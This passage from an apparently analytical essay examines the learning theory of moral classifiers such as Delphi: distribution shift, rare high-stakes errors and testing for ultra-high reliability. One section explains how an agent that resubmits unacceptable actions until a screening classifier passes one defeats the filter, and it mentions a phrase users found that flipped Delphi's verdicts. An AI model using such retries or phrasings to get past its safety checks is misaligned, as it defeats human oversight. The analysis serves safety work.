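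Separate error rates for different kinds of case would supply that information. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of medical cases and 0.9% of others, its error on the website is again about 1%, but its error in the hospital is only 6.4%. This calculation assumes that the hospital's medical questions resemble the website's. It also requires enough labelled medical cases to measure the classifier's error rate on them, and these are hard to collect when medical cases are rare.

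C is infinite if users bring any kind of case that the training distribution excludes, such as mercy killing for a classifier trained on ETHICS. Even a finite C is hard to establish. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes the same condition as a lower limit on the *weight ratio*, the probability of a set of cases in training divided by its probability in use. It concludes that estimating this ratio usefully from samples can take a prohibitive number of cases. A developer will therefore usually have to assume a value of C from what she knows about her users.

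### The three-term bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that remains useful for some shifts with an infinite C. It also allows the labels to change. For every rule h in H,

expected error in use ≤ expected error in training + Δ + λ.

Here "expected error in training" means the error under D, not the error on the particular training sample. Two rules in H may give different verdicts at one rate under D and at another under D′. The *divergence* Δ is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of rules in H.

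The remaining term, λ, measures how well a single rule can do in both training and use. Each rule in H has an expected error in training and an expected error in use. The rule with the smallest sum of the two is the *ideal joint rule* h*, and λ is that sum.

1. If h is wrong on a case in use, either h* is wrong on it too or h and h* disagree. The error of h in use is therefore at most the error of h* in use plus their rate of disagreement in use.
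2. By the definition of Δ, their rate of disagreement in use is at most their rate of disagreement in training plus Δ.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the error of h plus the error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

A developer can estimate the error in training from labelled cases. She can estimate Δ without new labels by collecting descriptions from both settings and training a classifier to tell which setting each came from. For some pair of rules in H, this classifier must give one answer where the two rules agree and the other where they disagree. If the best such classifier misidentifies 40% of the descriptions from each setting, the estimate of Δ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 20 percentage points. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero.

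The estimate of Δ also needs a margin for sampling error, and this margin can be large. For weighted sums of 20 features, with δ = 5%, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds 82 percentage points when there are 10,000 descriptions from each setting. A million from each reduces this to about 10 points. Unlabelled descriptions are easy to collect, so the larger sample may be feasible, but for a class as rich as all large neural networks the margin would be too large to be useful.

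A rich class also tends to have a large Δ. Redko and colleagues show two sets of points that a curved boundary can separate but a straight line cannot, so the measured divergence depends on which rules the class allows. A large network could probably recognise a hospital's questions from their vocabulary alone, so Δ might be close to 100 percentage points even if the vocabulary had no effect on the right verdict.

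Measuring λ requires labels from use. Hendrycks and colleagues provide a rare indication of its size by asking annotators in India to judge the common-sense test cases in ETHICS, which people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled. The Indian annotators matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. Any classifier must disagree with one group wherever the two groups' labels differ, so its error rates on the two sets of labels add up to at least 6.1%. When a classifier moves from one group to the other, λ is therefore at least 6.1%, even though the cases are identical and Δ is zero. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but the dataset's builders had chosen these cases for being clear-cut, and λ is likely to be larger for ordinary questions.

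### What unlabelled cases cannot settle

A better proof can't remove the need for Δ and λ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered learners that have labelled cases from training and unlabelled cases from use. As Redko and colleagues report, they proved that under covariate shift, a small λ alone is not enough for such a learner to succeed, and neither is a small Δ alone. For each condition, they constructed problems in which every such learner, however large its samples, has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the cases in use.

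One of their constructions has a simple moral version. Suppose that the only feature of a case is the minute at which someone starts practising the drums, and that each rule in H accepts everything before some cut-off. The training cases all fall on odd minutes and are acceptable, while the cases in use all fall on even minutes and are unacceptable. Because the two sets of minutes interleave, no cut-off can separate them and Δ is tiny. The rule that accepts everything fits the training data perfectly but is always wrong in use. The example is unrealistic as ethics, but it shows that cases in use can look like the training cases and still need different verdicts.

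A common remedy for shift is *reweighting*, which gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble the cases in use. It can help or do harm, and the developer may be unable to tell which. Suppose a classifier judges when somebody may run a washing machine in a block of flats, and each rule in H has the form "acceptable from 8 a.m. until time t". The training cases are spread evenly over the day. According to their labels, running the machine is acceptable from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m., unacceptable from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., and acceptable from 6 a.m. to 8 a.m. The best rule sets t to 11 p.m. and is wrong only between 6 a.m. and 8 a.m., an error of 8%.

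Now suppose users ask only about the time between 6 and 8 a.m. The original rule is wrong every time. Reweighting gives the early cases more weight, so the learner chooses the rule that accepts the whole day, which is right every time. In another block, users ask the same questions but the residents consider early washing unacceptable, so the original rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The labelled training cases and the unlabelled questions are identical for both blocks, so the developer cannot determine from them whether to reweight.

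Covariate shift would exclude the second block, because it requires the labels to stay the same. Learning can still be very expensive when they do. In a result from Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, H contains only two rules, "accept everything" and "reject everything", and one of them is perfect in use. C is 2, Δ is zero, and a single labelled case from use would identify the right rule. Yet a learner without that label needs a combined sample of at least

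√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible cases).

With ε = δ = 5%, this is about 920 cases for 20 yes/no features, and about 10^15 for 100 features. Roughly, so many are needed because the training data contain both acceptable and unacceptable cases, while users bring only one kind. If nothing links one case to another, the learner can find out which kind only when the same case appears in both the training data and the sample from use, which is unlikely when there are many possible cases. Real moral cases resemble one another, but Redko and colleagues explain that even when similar cases must have similar labels, the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Most of the cases needed can be unlabelled ones from use, so Ben-David and Urner also see their work as evidence that such cases are useful.

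Another approach is to make the two settings look alike to the classifier. In *domain-adversarial* learning, a network learns an internal description of each case that helps predict the verdict but doesn't show which setting the case came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the setting may itself affect the right answer. Sharing a patient's test results may be acceptable in a message between her doctors but not in a post on a public forum. If the description leaves out this difference, the classifier gives both cases the same verdict, and one of them is wrong. Making the cases look alike also can't supply labels for kinds of case that the training data lack.

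A developer is better placed if she has training data from several settings and knows in what proportions cases from those settings will occur in use. Redko and colleagues describe a 2008 result by Mansour and others about combining classifiers when each setting has its own. A fixed weighted average of their outputs can have an expected error of one half even if each classifier is perfect in its own setting. But if the developer weights the classifiers for each case by the probability that it came from each setting, the combined classifier's expected error is no higher than the worst error of any classifier in its own setting. The hospital's classifier would then get most of the weight on a question about dosage, and the school's on a question about homework.

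The most dependable remedy is to label some cases from use. Ben-David and colleagues analyse how much weight a learner should give to its old data once it has these new labels. In their approximation, the old data stop being useful when the number of new labels exceeds d/A², where d is the VC dimension of H and A is the sum of λ, the estimate of Δ and that estimate's margin. For weighted sums of 20 features and an A of 20 percentage points, that number is 525. New labels are even more useful for testing. Testing a finished classifier on 1,000 random cases from use estimates its error there with the usual margin of 3.9 points at 95% confidence, without requiring C, Δ or λ. This guarantee holds as long as users keep asking the same kinds of question.

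### An agent that searches for approval

Selection can defeat a classifier even if the distribution of cases it screens never changes. Suppose a classifier screens a software agent's actions and wrongly passes one unacceptable action in 1,000. If the agent proposes n unacceptable actions, each drawn independently from the distribution on which the developer measured that rate, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^n.

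| Unacceptable actions proposed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An agent that keeps proposing unacceptable actions until the classifier passes one will need 1,000 attempts on average. The classifier's error rate on these proposals is still the measured 0.1%, but every action the agent carries out is one of those errors.

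The bound with C also covers selection. If an agent chooses one of n independent proposals, by whatever method, it can choose an action of a given kind only if at least one proposal is of that kind. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is of that kind is at most n times the probability for a single proposal. Selecting from n proposals therefore creates a shift with a C of at most n. A filter with an error of 0.1% still has an error of at most 1% after selection from ten proposals, but after selection from 1,000 the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A developer can protect a guarantee by limiting how often an agent may try again after a refusal.

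Real proposals are rarely independent. An agent gains nothing by repeating the same action, because a deterministic classifier gives the same verdict each time. But an agent that learns from refusals may do far better than random search. The visitors who discovered that "if I really want to" changed Delphi's verdict could use the same phrase for many different crimes.

The problem is worse when the classifier scores actions and the agent chooses the one with the highest score. The agent's *regret* is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action it chooses. Suppose there are 10,000 actions with true values between 0 and 1. The classifier scores 9,999 of them exactly right, and the best of these is worth 0.95, but it gives a score of 1 to the remaining action, which is worth 0. The average error is 0.0001, but the agent chooses the worthless action, so its regret is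 0.95.

A bound on the largest error would prevent this. If every score is within η of the true value, the regret is at most 2η, since the agent can overrate its choice and underrate the best action by at most η each. But learning theory usually bounds the average error over a distribution, which permits large errors on rare actions. A maximising agent will choose one of those actions if its score is high enough.

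Hendrycks and colleagues found errors of this kind when they trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to score how pleasant situations are. It ranked 79.5% of ordinary test pairs correctly. But it gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2, winning $101,000 a score of 14.9, and winning $101,101 only 11.5. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. An agent that maximised this score would choose the smallest prize, and would choose everyone's death over the accident.

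### How far classifiers have generalised in practice

ETHICS includes a second test set that shows how much the selection of cases can lower a score. Hendrycks and colleagues made it by *adversarial filtration*, which removes cases that models can classify from superficial cues. The table gives their 2020 results for common-sense morality, where guessing would score 50%. The word-averaging model used a simple average of word representations, GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt, and the other models were trained on ETHICS examples.

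| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 1.5 times |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% | 66.0% | 1.3 times |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 3.8 times |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 4.3 times |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 3.8 times |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 2.8 times |

BERT-large's error was 4.3 times as high on the hard set as on the ordinary one. If the labels are equally reliable in both sets, the bound with C implies that some kinds of case are at least 4.3 times as common in the hard set. Scores on the ordinary set also did not predict which model would do best on the hard one. GPT-3 was second from last on the ordinary cases and first on the hard ones, probably because it had not learned the superficial cues that the filter removed.

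The hard set doesn't represent the questions users are likely to ask, and a filter designed against the models of 2020 is little guide to which cases later models get wrong. Thomas and colleagues measured 96% for GPT-4.1 on short ETHICS cases, well above the 2020 scores, though leaked test cases may account for part of the difference.

Jiang and colleagues tested generalisation more directly by writing 259 new situations that add context to simple actions. Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When the added context made human judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction. When the researchers also compared the size of the shifts, agreement fell to 74.5%.

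The perfect score for direction is impressive, but the situations appear to come in families. Those Jiang and colleagues print include more than a dozen variants of ignoring a phone call. With 259 independent comparisons, a perfect score would limit the failure rate to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. With only 25 independent families, the limit would be about 11%. The researchers also wrote the situations themselves, so the result applies to the kinds of context that occurred to them.

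Delphi also outperformed the best comparison model at detecting hate speech when the training and test examples came from different datasets. Its lead was 8.5% in one test and 1.3% in the other.

No bound in this section would have predicted these successes. C is infinite when the training distribution excludes a combination of action and context, and the three-term bound is vacuous for a class of networks with 11 billion weights. Pretraining is again the likely explanation, since many situations missing from the Norm Bank were not entirely new to Delphi's base model.

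That background can fail without warning. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive.

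## Why does a low expected error say little about rare, high-stakes cases?

Suppose every case in training, testing and use is an independent draw from the same distribution D, and every label is correct. Expected error is still an average over all cases, so if the gravest cases are rare, it can be very low even when the classifier gets all of them wrong.

### How much error a small region can hold

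The *high-stakes region* R is the set of cases in which a wrong verdict does grave or irreversible harm. It might include a plan to poison a water supply, or a parent's question about whether to wait before calling an ambulance. Let p be the probability that a case from D falls in R, and let the *conditional error* in R be the share of those cases that the classifier gets wrong. Then

expected error = p × error in R + (1 − p) × error outside R.

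The last term is never negative, so if the expected error is at most ε,

error in R ≤ ε/p.

When p is at most ε, this limit is at least 100%, so any error rate in R is possible. A better proof would not lower the limit, because a classifier that makes all its mistakes in R reaches it. The table gives the highest possible error in R for several values of ε and p.

| Expected error at most | R is 10% of cases | R is 1% | R is 0.1% | R is 0.01% |
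|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Suppose a classifier has an expected error of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is high-stakes. Getting every high-stakes case wrong instead of right would raise its expected error by only 0.01 percentage points. A developer could not detect this in the overall score even with the full Norm Bank test set, which has a margin of error of 0.4 points.

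Two classifiers with the same expected error can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose a wrong verdict causes one unit of harm in an ordinary case and a million units in a case from R. A classifier with an expected error of 1% and no mistakes in R causes an average of 0.01 units of harm per case. A classifier with the same expected error that gets every case in R wrong causes about 100 units per case, which is 10,000 times as much.

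A kind of case that makes up a tiny share of D may still come up often in a widely used system. Jiang and colleagues report that the public demonstration of Delphi received more than four million queries. If one query in 10,000 were high-stakes, about 400 of those queries would be high-stakes.

### Samples without a single high-stakes case

A learner can learn about R from labelled cases only if some of them fall in R. The probability that m independent draws all fall outside R is (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm). If p is one in a million and the sample has 1.7 million cases, the advertised size of the Norm Bank, the sample has an 18% chance of containing no high-stakes cases.

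The chance of having no high-stakes case would be higher for Delphi, at 25%, because Jiang and colleagues kept some of the Norm Bank for validation and testing, which left 1,388,260 items for training. If those items represent only about 240,000 separate judgements, in line with the earlier estimate for the whole Norm Bank, the chance is 79%. The test set has the same problem. If its 98,627 cases are independent, there is a 91% chance that none falls in R, and then even a perfect test score would provide no direct evidence about R.

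A sample can also contain plenty of high-stakes cases and still miss most kinds of them. Suppose that R makes up one case in 10,000 and consists of 1,000 equally common kinds, such as poisonings, medical emergencies and threats of violence. A sample of 1.7 million cases will contain about 170 from R. But each kind has a probability of only one in ten million, so it has an 84% chance of being absent from the sample, and on average about 840 of the 1,000 kinds will be missing. How much this matters depends on how well the learner can generalise from one kind to another, for example from a verdict about poisoning a reservoir to a question about withholding insulin.

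### What minimising the average rewards

Even when the sample includes a high-stakes case, a learner that minimises average error gives it the same weight as any other case. Suppose that a sample of 10,000 includes one high-stakes case and that the learner has to choose between two rules. The first rule gets 100 ordinary cases wrong and the high-stakes case right. The second gets 98 ordinary cases and the high-stakes case wrong, which makes 99 errors. The learner picks the second rule because it makes fewer errors, even if the extra mistake is about, say, a poisoning and the two it avoids are about late arrivals.

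Giving the high-stakes case more weight in training would reverse the choice, but someone must first identify it as high-stakes. Reweighting also does not help with kinds of case that are missing from the sample.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied how a learner should treat rare cases if the only goal is to minimise average error. In his model, the data are a mixture of many kinds of case, and all cases of one kind have the same label. The frequencies of the kinds are *long-tailed*: a few kinds are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. The learner isn't given the frequency of any particular kind in advance. Feldman cites evidence that collections of images and text are long-tailed in this way.

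One of his numerical examples has 50,000 kinds and a sample of 50,000 cases. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the sampled cases are then *singletons*, the only ones of their kind in the sample. The chance that a new case belongs to a kind missing from the sample is also about 17%. If there are two labels and other kinds give no clue, every learner is wrong on half of those new cases on average, so no learner's expected error is below 8.5%.

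Feldman then asks whether the learner should memorise the labels of the singletons. Memorising is useful only if the kind turns up again. Its expected frequency, given that it appeared exactly once in n cases, is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and E denotes an average over kinds. In the example, τ is 0.47/n, or about one in 106,000. A learner that gives the wrong label to one singleton therefore adds about that much to its expected error. This is negligible for one case, but a learner that merely guesses on all 8,500 or so singletons has an expected error about four percentage points higher than necessary.

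The learner cannot avoid the loss by memorising only the useful singletons, because a single example doesn't show whether its kind will turn up about once in every n cases or practically never again. To benefit from the more frequent kinds, the learner has to memorise every singleton.

This result is partly reassuring for moral classifiers. A learner that comes close to the lowest possible average error will memorise the only example of genocide in its training data, so minimising average error doesn't always mean neglecting rare cases. But it will memorise the only example about folding napkins for the same reason, and doing so reduces expected error by the same amount. It will also memorise a singleton's label if an annotator clicked the wrong button, whereas for a common kind of case, other examples would correct the mistake. Feldman shows that fitting a singleton's label is the best policy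 whenever that label is more likely to be right than any other, even if labels are sometimes wrong.

The gain also depends on some kinds having a frequency of around 1/n. Feldman proves that if every kind is either much more common than 1/n or rarer than some small θ, ignoring a singleton adds at most 2θ to a learner's expected error. If the rare kinds each have a probability below one in a billion, that is at most two in a billion. A learner that knew the true frequencies could skip all such cases with almost no increase in its average error.

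### When a learner cannot memorise freely

Developers often limit memorisation on purpose, for example by penalising complicated rules, compressing the network, or adding noise in training so that nobody can extract private data from it. Feldman shows that these limits reduce accuracy more in some groups of cases than in others.

In his example, each case has one of ten labels, and the data come from two groups, each with 5,000 kinds of case. The sample has 50,000 cases from the first group and 10,000 from the second. The best possible learner has an expected error of 1.8% in the first group and 11.3% in the second, which averages to 3.4% over the sample. If adding an example to the training data can raise the learner's chance of giving that example's label by at most one half, the error rises by at least 1.5 percentage points in the first group and 3.5 in the second. The average is then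 only about 5.2%, while the second group's error is at least 14.8%.

Feldman reports that other researchers observed the same pattern in practice, with both privacy methods and compression increasing error most on atypical examples. This is a drawback of the compression bounds for large networks, because compression may reduce accuracy mostly on unusual cases. A compressed moral classifier could then have a better guarantee than the original but a higher error in R.

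Choosing a learner by its generalisation bound can have a similar effect. A bound that holds for all possible frequencies must allow for the possibility that no singleton's kind will appear again. Feldman shows that a developer who used standard bounds of this sort to decide how many labels to memorise would not memorise any singletons.

Most of the direct evidence for Feldman's theory comes from images. He reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from the training sets of several image classifiers, which lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many unusual test images on which accuracy depended on a single similar training image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts that memorisation is necessary in the settings theorists have analysed, but considers it unclear how far this extends to more typical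 datasets. Pretraining is another reason for caution in applying the theory to moral classifiers, since a kind of case that appears once among the labelled examples may have appeared thousands of times in the base model's training text.

### Genocide, if it creates jobs

Delphi erred on a rare and very grave case when it labelled "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay, although it labelled genocide without that condition as wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this a mistake that humans rarely make. Delphi also labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as acceptable.

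Jiang and colleagues say that harmless contexts that usually accompany good actions can wrongly reverse Delphi's verdict on a bad one. Minimising average error could easily produce this pattern. Suppose one case in 1,000 mentions a benefit such as creating jobs, and the action is acceptable in 99.9% of those cases. A rule that accepts every case that mentions such a benefit is wrong on only one in a million of all cases. Almost any other improvement to the classifier would reduce the average error by more than correcting this rule would.

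The genocide verdict shows that Delphi could match people's judgments on 92.8% of a random sample of cases and still label genocide acceptable. It doesn't show how often Delphi is wrong in R, because people found the verdict by looking for failures.

The human-rights test is more systematic. Its published percentages imply 105 failures among the 8,094 statements, 30 of them among the 494 statements about socioeconomic groups. So 6% of the statements produced 29% of the failures. The overall failure rate of 1.3% guarantees only that the rate for socioeconomic groups was at most 105/494, or 21%. The actual rate was 30/494, or 6%, which is well below this limit but more than four times the overall rate.

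### What targeted retraining changed

When Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi on corrected queries from its public demonstration, they chose queries that would fill gaps in the Norm Bank. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 concerned race and 30,000 concerned other social identities. The queries also included trade-offs between costs and benefits, such as "mass genocide for greater good", which the Norm Bank under-represented. The table shows failure rates on the human-rights test before and after the retraining.

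| Statements about | Original Delphi | Retrained Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 1.10% |
| Nationality | 0.97% | 0.28% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Disability | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| All groups | 1.30% | 0.68% |

Retraining removed about half of the failures, including two-thirds of those about socioeconomic groups. Failures about religion appeared to double, but this probably means there were two instead of one. With the "should have" wording, the overall failure rate fell less, from 0.19% to 0.14%, or from about 15 failures to 11.

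Accuracy on the Norm Bank could stay the same despite this improvement because expected error is an average, and correcting a small share of cases barely changes it. The researchers would not have noticed the improvement if they had measured only the average. They also had to know roughly where to look. Their new data came from questions that users had already asked, so it could not cover a grave kind of case that nobody had thought to try. Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the retrained system still classified genocide that creates jobs as acceptable.

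Delphi Hybrid, their version of Delphi with added moral rules, addresses such cases more directly. It works in four steps.

1. It rewords the description and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole description, the rewordings and the parts, along with verdicts from moral rules such as "do not kill".
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
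4. It searches for a large set of verdicts with as few contradictions as possible, then takes the majority verdict of that set.

For "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid system discards the favourable verdict on achieving a greater good and classifies the action as wrong. If its 3.7% gain on morally charged queries and 2.0% loss on the Norm Bank are both in percentage points, the hybrid has a lower expected error than Delphi only when charged queries make up more than 35% of cases. Choosing between the two systems by their expected error on everyday cases would therefore mean rejecting the one that handles charged queries better.

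### A classifier may do well on rare cases anyway

One reply is that ε/p is only an upper limit on the error in R, and there are reasons to expect that a classifier often does well there. If mistakes were spread evenly over all cases, a classifier with an expected error of 1% would also have an error of 1% in R. The error could be lower still, because many grave cases are morally easy. People agree that genocide is wrong even if they disagree about practising the drums at lunchtime. A large language model has also been trained on a lot of text about atrocities, crimes and medical emergencies, even if its labelled examples include few of them.

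*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers some theoretical support, extending Feldman's argument by suggesting that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. A network that had learned about genocide from one example and about job creation from others might correctly judge a case that combines them.

This isn't reliable, since Delphi condemned genocide by itself but still failed on the combination. Mistakes also aren't always spread evenly. In the human-rights test, they clustered in a few groups. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, four language models disagreed with a relationship forum most on posts that typically involved abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. Some high-stakes questions are also hard, such as when to withdraw treatment from a dying patient.

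The reply is correct about what the bound implies, and later models probably make fewer errors like Delphi's. But that "probably" is a judgement based on pretraining and the nature of grave cases, not on a calculated δ. To measure the error rate, a developer has to test the classifier on cases from R, which takes a lot of work when such cases are rare.

### Doing as well as people

Shaw and colleagues would object that the standard is too high, because they require machines only to do at least as well as people. They compare their requirement to the common argument that self-driving cars need not be infallible.

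The strength of this reply depends on which error rates a developer compares. Suppose a person gives the wrong verdict on 6% of ordinary cases but on only one in 1,000 of the cases in R, because she slows down and thinks when a life is at stake. A classifier with an expected error of 1% is far better than her on average, but if R makes up one case in 10,000, the classifier could be wrong on every case in R. To match her there, it would need an error rate of at most 0.1% in R. Expected error alone could guarantee this only if it were at most one in ten million. The human standard is therefore much more demanding in grave cases than a low average error.

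The comparison with cars supports this stricter reading. People judge the safety of self-driving cars largely by how often they crash and how badly they injure people. People wouldn't accept a car that matched a good driver's steering in 99% of decisions if the other 1% included every decision about pedestrians. To meet the same standard, a moral classifier would have to do no more harm than people do, and expected error doesn't measure harm.

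Shaw and colleagues make two further allowances that are hard to extend to R. They would give a machine enough time to learn its society's values before requiring it to behave acceptably. People treat children this way, but they also keep children away from decisions that could kill someone. Shaw and colleagues also say that not every machine has to behave ideally, provided that a population of machines largely follows society's moral laws. This works best if different machines have different faults. Suppose that each of 1,000 people independently has a 1% chance of misjudging one grave kind of case. About ten of them will misjudge it, and the others can object. If 1,000 machines run the same classifier, and it has a 1% chance of this fault, the expected number of faulty judges is still ten. But there is a 99% chance that none of the machines has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do,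 in which case none of them can object.

### Where single mistakes are cheap

Average error is a good measure for some uses. If no single mistake does more than c units of harm, the expected total harm over N cases is at most N × ε × c. Suppose a filter screens a million comments with an expected error of 1%, and a moderator needs two minutes to correct each mistake. The expected time spent on corrections is at most 20,000 minutes, or about 330 hours, no matter which comments the filter gets wrong.

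The situation improves further if the classifier can learn from its mistakes. Suppose some rule in H is perfect and someone supplies the right verdict after each error. The learner can then give the majority verdict of the rules that fit the feedback so far. Each time this verdict is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are eliminated. With the 3.5 billion conjunctions from the earlier example, the learner can make at most 31 mistakes, however many cases arrive. This holds even if the distribution D changes, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

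This is a strong argument for using average error in low-stakes settings, but it assumes that R is empty. If a single mistake can do a million units of harm instead of one, the bound on total harm is a million times as large. The limit of 31 mistakes doesn't determine which cases they fall on, so one of them could cause a death, and correcting the mistake afterwards would help only later users.

Minor mistakes can also add up. If 1% of the comments on a website come from homeless people, a filter with an expected error of 1% could hide every one of their comments. Each wrong decision would take up only two minutes of the moderator's time, but together they would exclude a whole group from the discussion. Mistakes also accumulate before anyone notices them. If a filter screens a million comments a day with an error of 1% and moderators take a week to notice a pattern, it will have made 70,000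 mistakes by then, and the damage may no longer be small or easy to undo.

Whether average error is an adequate standard therefore depends on how people use the verdicts. It is reasonable for a filter whose decisions people can quickly reverse, or for a program that chooses sentences for a story, but poor for advice to someone living with a violent partner. For a software agent, the answer can change from one action to the next, because the agent may be able to restore a file it edited but not recall a message it sent.

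## How many labelled cases would a guarantee for the rare ones take?

Testing a classifier in the high-stakes region R takes only a modest number of cases from R, but if such cases are rare, a developer may have to look through millions of ordinary ones to find enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier misjudges a share q of cases of some kind. The probability that it judges n independent cases of that kind correctly is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). If q is above 3/n, this is below e^(−3), or about 5%. So a developer who sees no errors in n random cases of that kind can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. When a test finds no errors, this bound is much tighter than the held-out test bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. After 299 correct verdicts, it is 1% rather than 7.1%.

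The table shows how many error-free cases from R a developer needs at 95% confidence, and how many random cases from D will contain that many on average.

| Limit on the error in R | Error-free cases from R | Random cases if R is 1% of D | Random cases if R is 0.01% of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 million | 300 million |

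If one case in 10,000 is high-stakes, finding 299 of them means reading about 3 million random cases. At 30 seconds a case, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A test set as large as the Norm Bank's, with 98,627 cases, would contain about ten high-stakes cases, and ten correct verdicts would show only that the error rate on high-stakes cases is at most 26%.

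A classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate in R is 0.5%, it gets all 299 cases right only 22% of the time, and at 0.1% it does so 74% of the time. A developer who decides beforehand to tolerate one error needs 473 cases, or 628 to tolerate two. If she changes the classifier after an error, she has to start again with new cases.

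### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend such figures as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

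In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure.

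They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the last bug.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring how often a single system fails.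 A panel of AI judges has the same weakness if their errors are correlated.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, her probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

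The odds of another t₀ hours without failure are therefore even. By the same reasoning, a classifier that has judged 299 high-stakes cases correctly has about an even chance of judging all of the next 299 correctly.

This approach leaves more room for other evidence, such as the record of the team that built the system, but that evidence is usually weak. Suppose a development method has met its target in all n previous projects. If the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the method will meet its target next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such a record with testing helps, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

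Classifiers have an advantage over flight software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, because they can process test cases much faster than users supply grave ones. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take 16 days. However, somebody has to decide whether each of a classifier's verdicts is right. If that takes 30 seconds per case, the testing would take 13 years.

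Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a moral classifier, the oracle is a person. If labellers misjudge one grave case in 1,000, a perfect classifier tested on 30,000 grave cases would disagree with the labels about 30 times. The developer could not then show an error rate of 0.01% without having someone re-examine every disagreement.

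Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Most developers could test a classifier on 299 high-stakes cases, but not on 30 million.

### Weighting errors by harm

To decide what error rate is low enough, a developer can assign a cost to each kind of mistake and limit the expected cost per case. Suppose a catastrophe costs as much as a million minor errors, and she will accept an expected cost from catastrophes of 0.1 minor errors per case. Then

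rate of catastrophic errors × 1,000,000 ≤ 0.1,

so the rate may be at most one in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30 million random cases with no catastrophic error among them.

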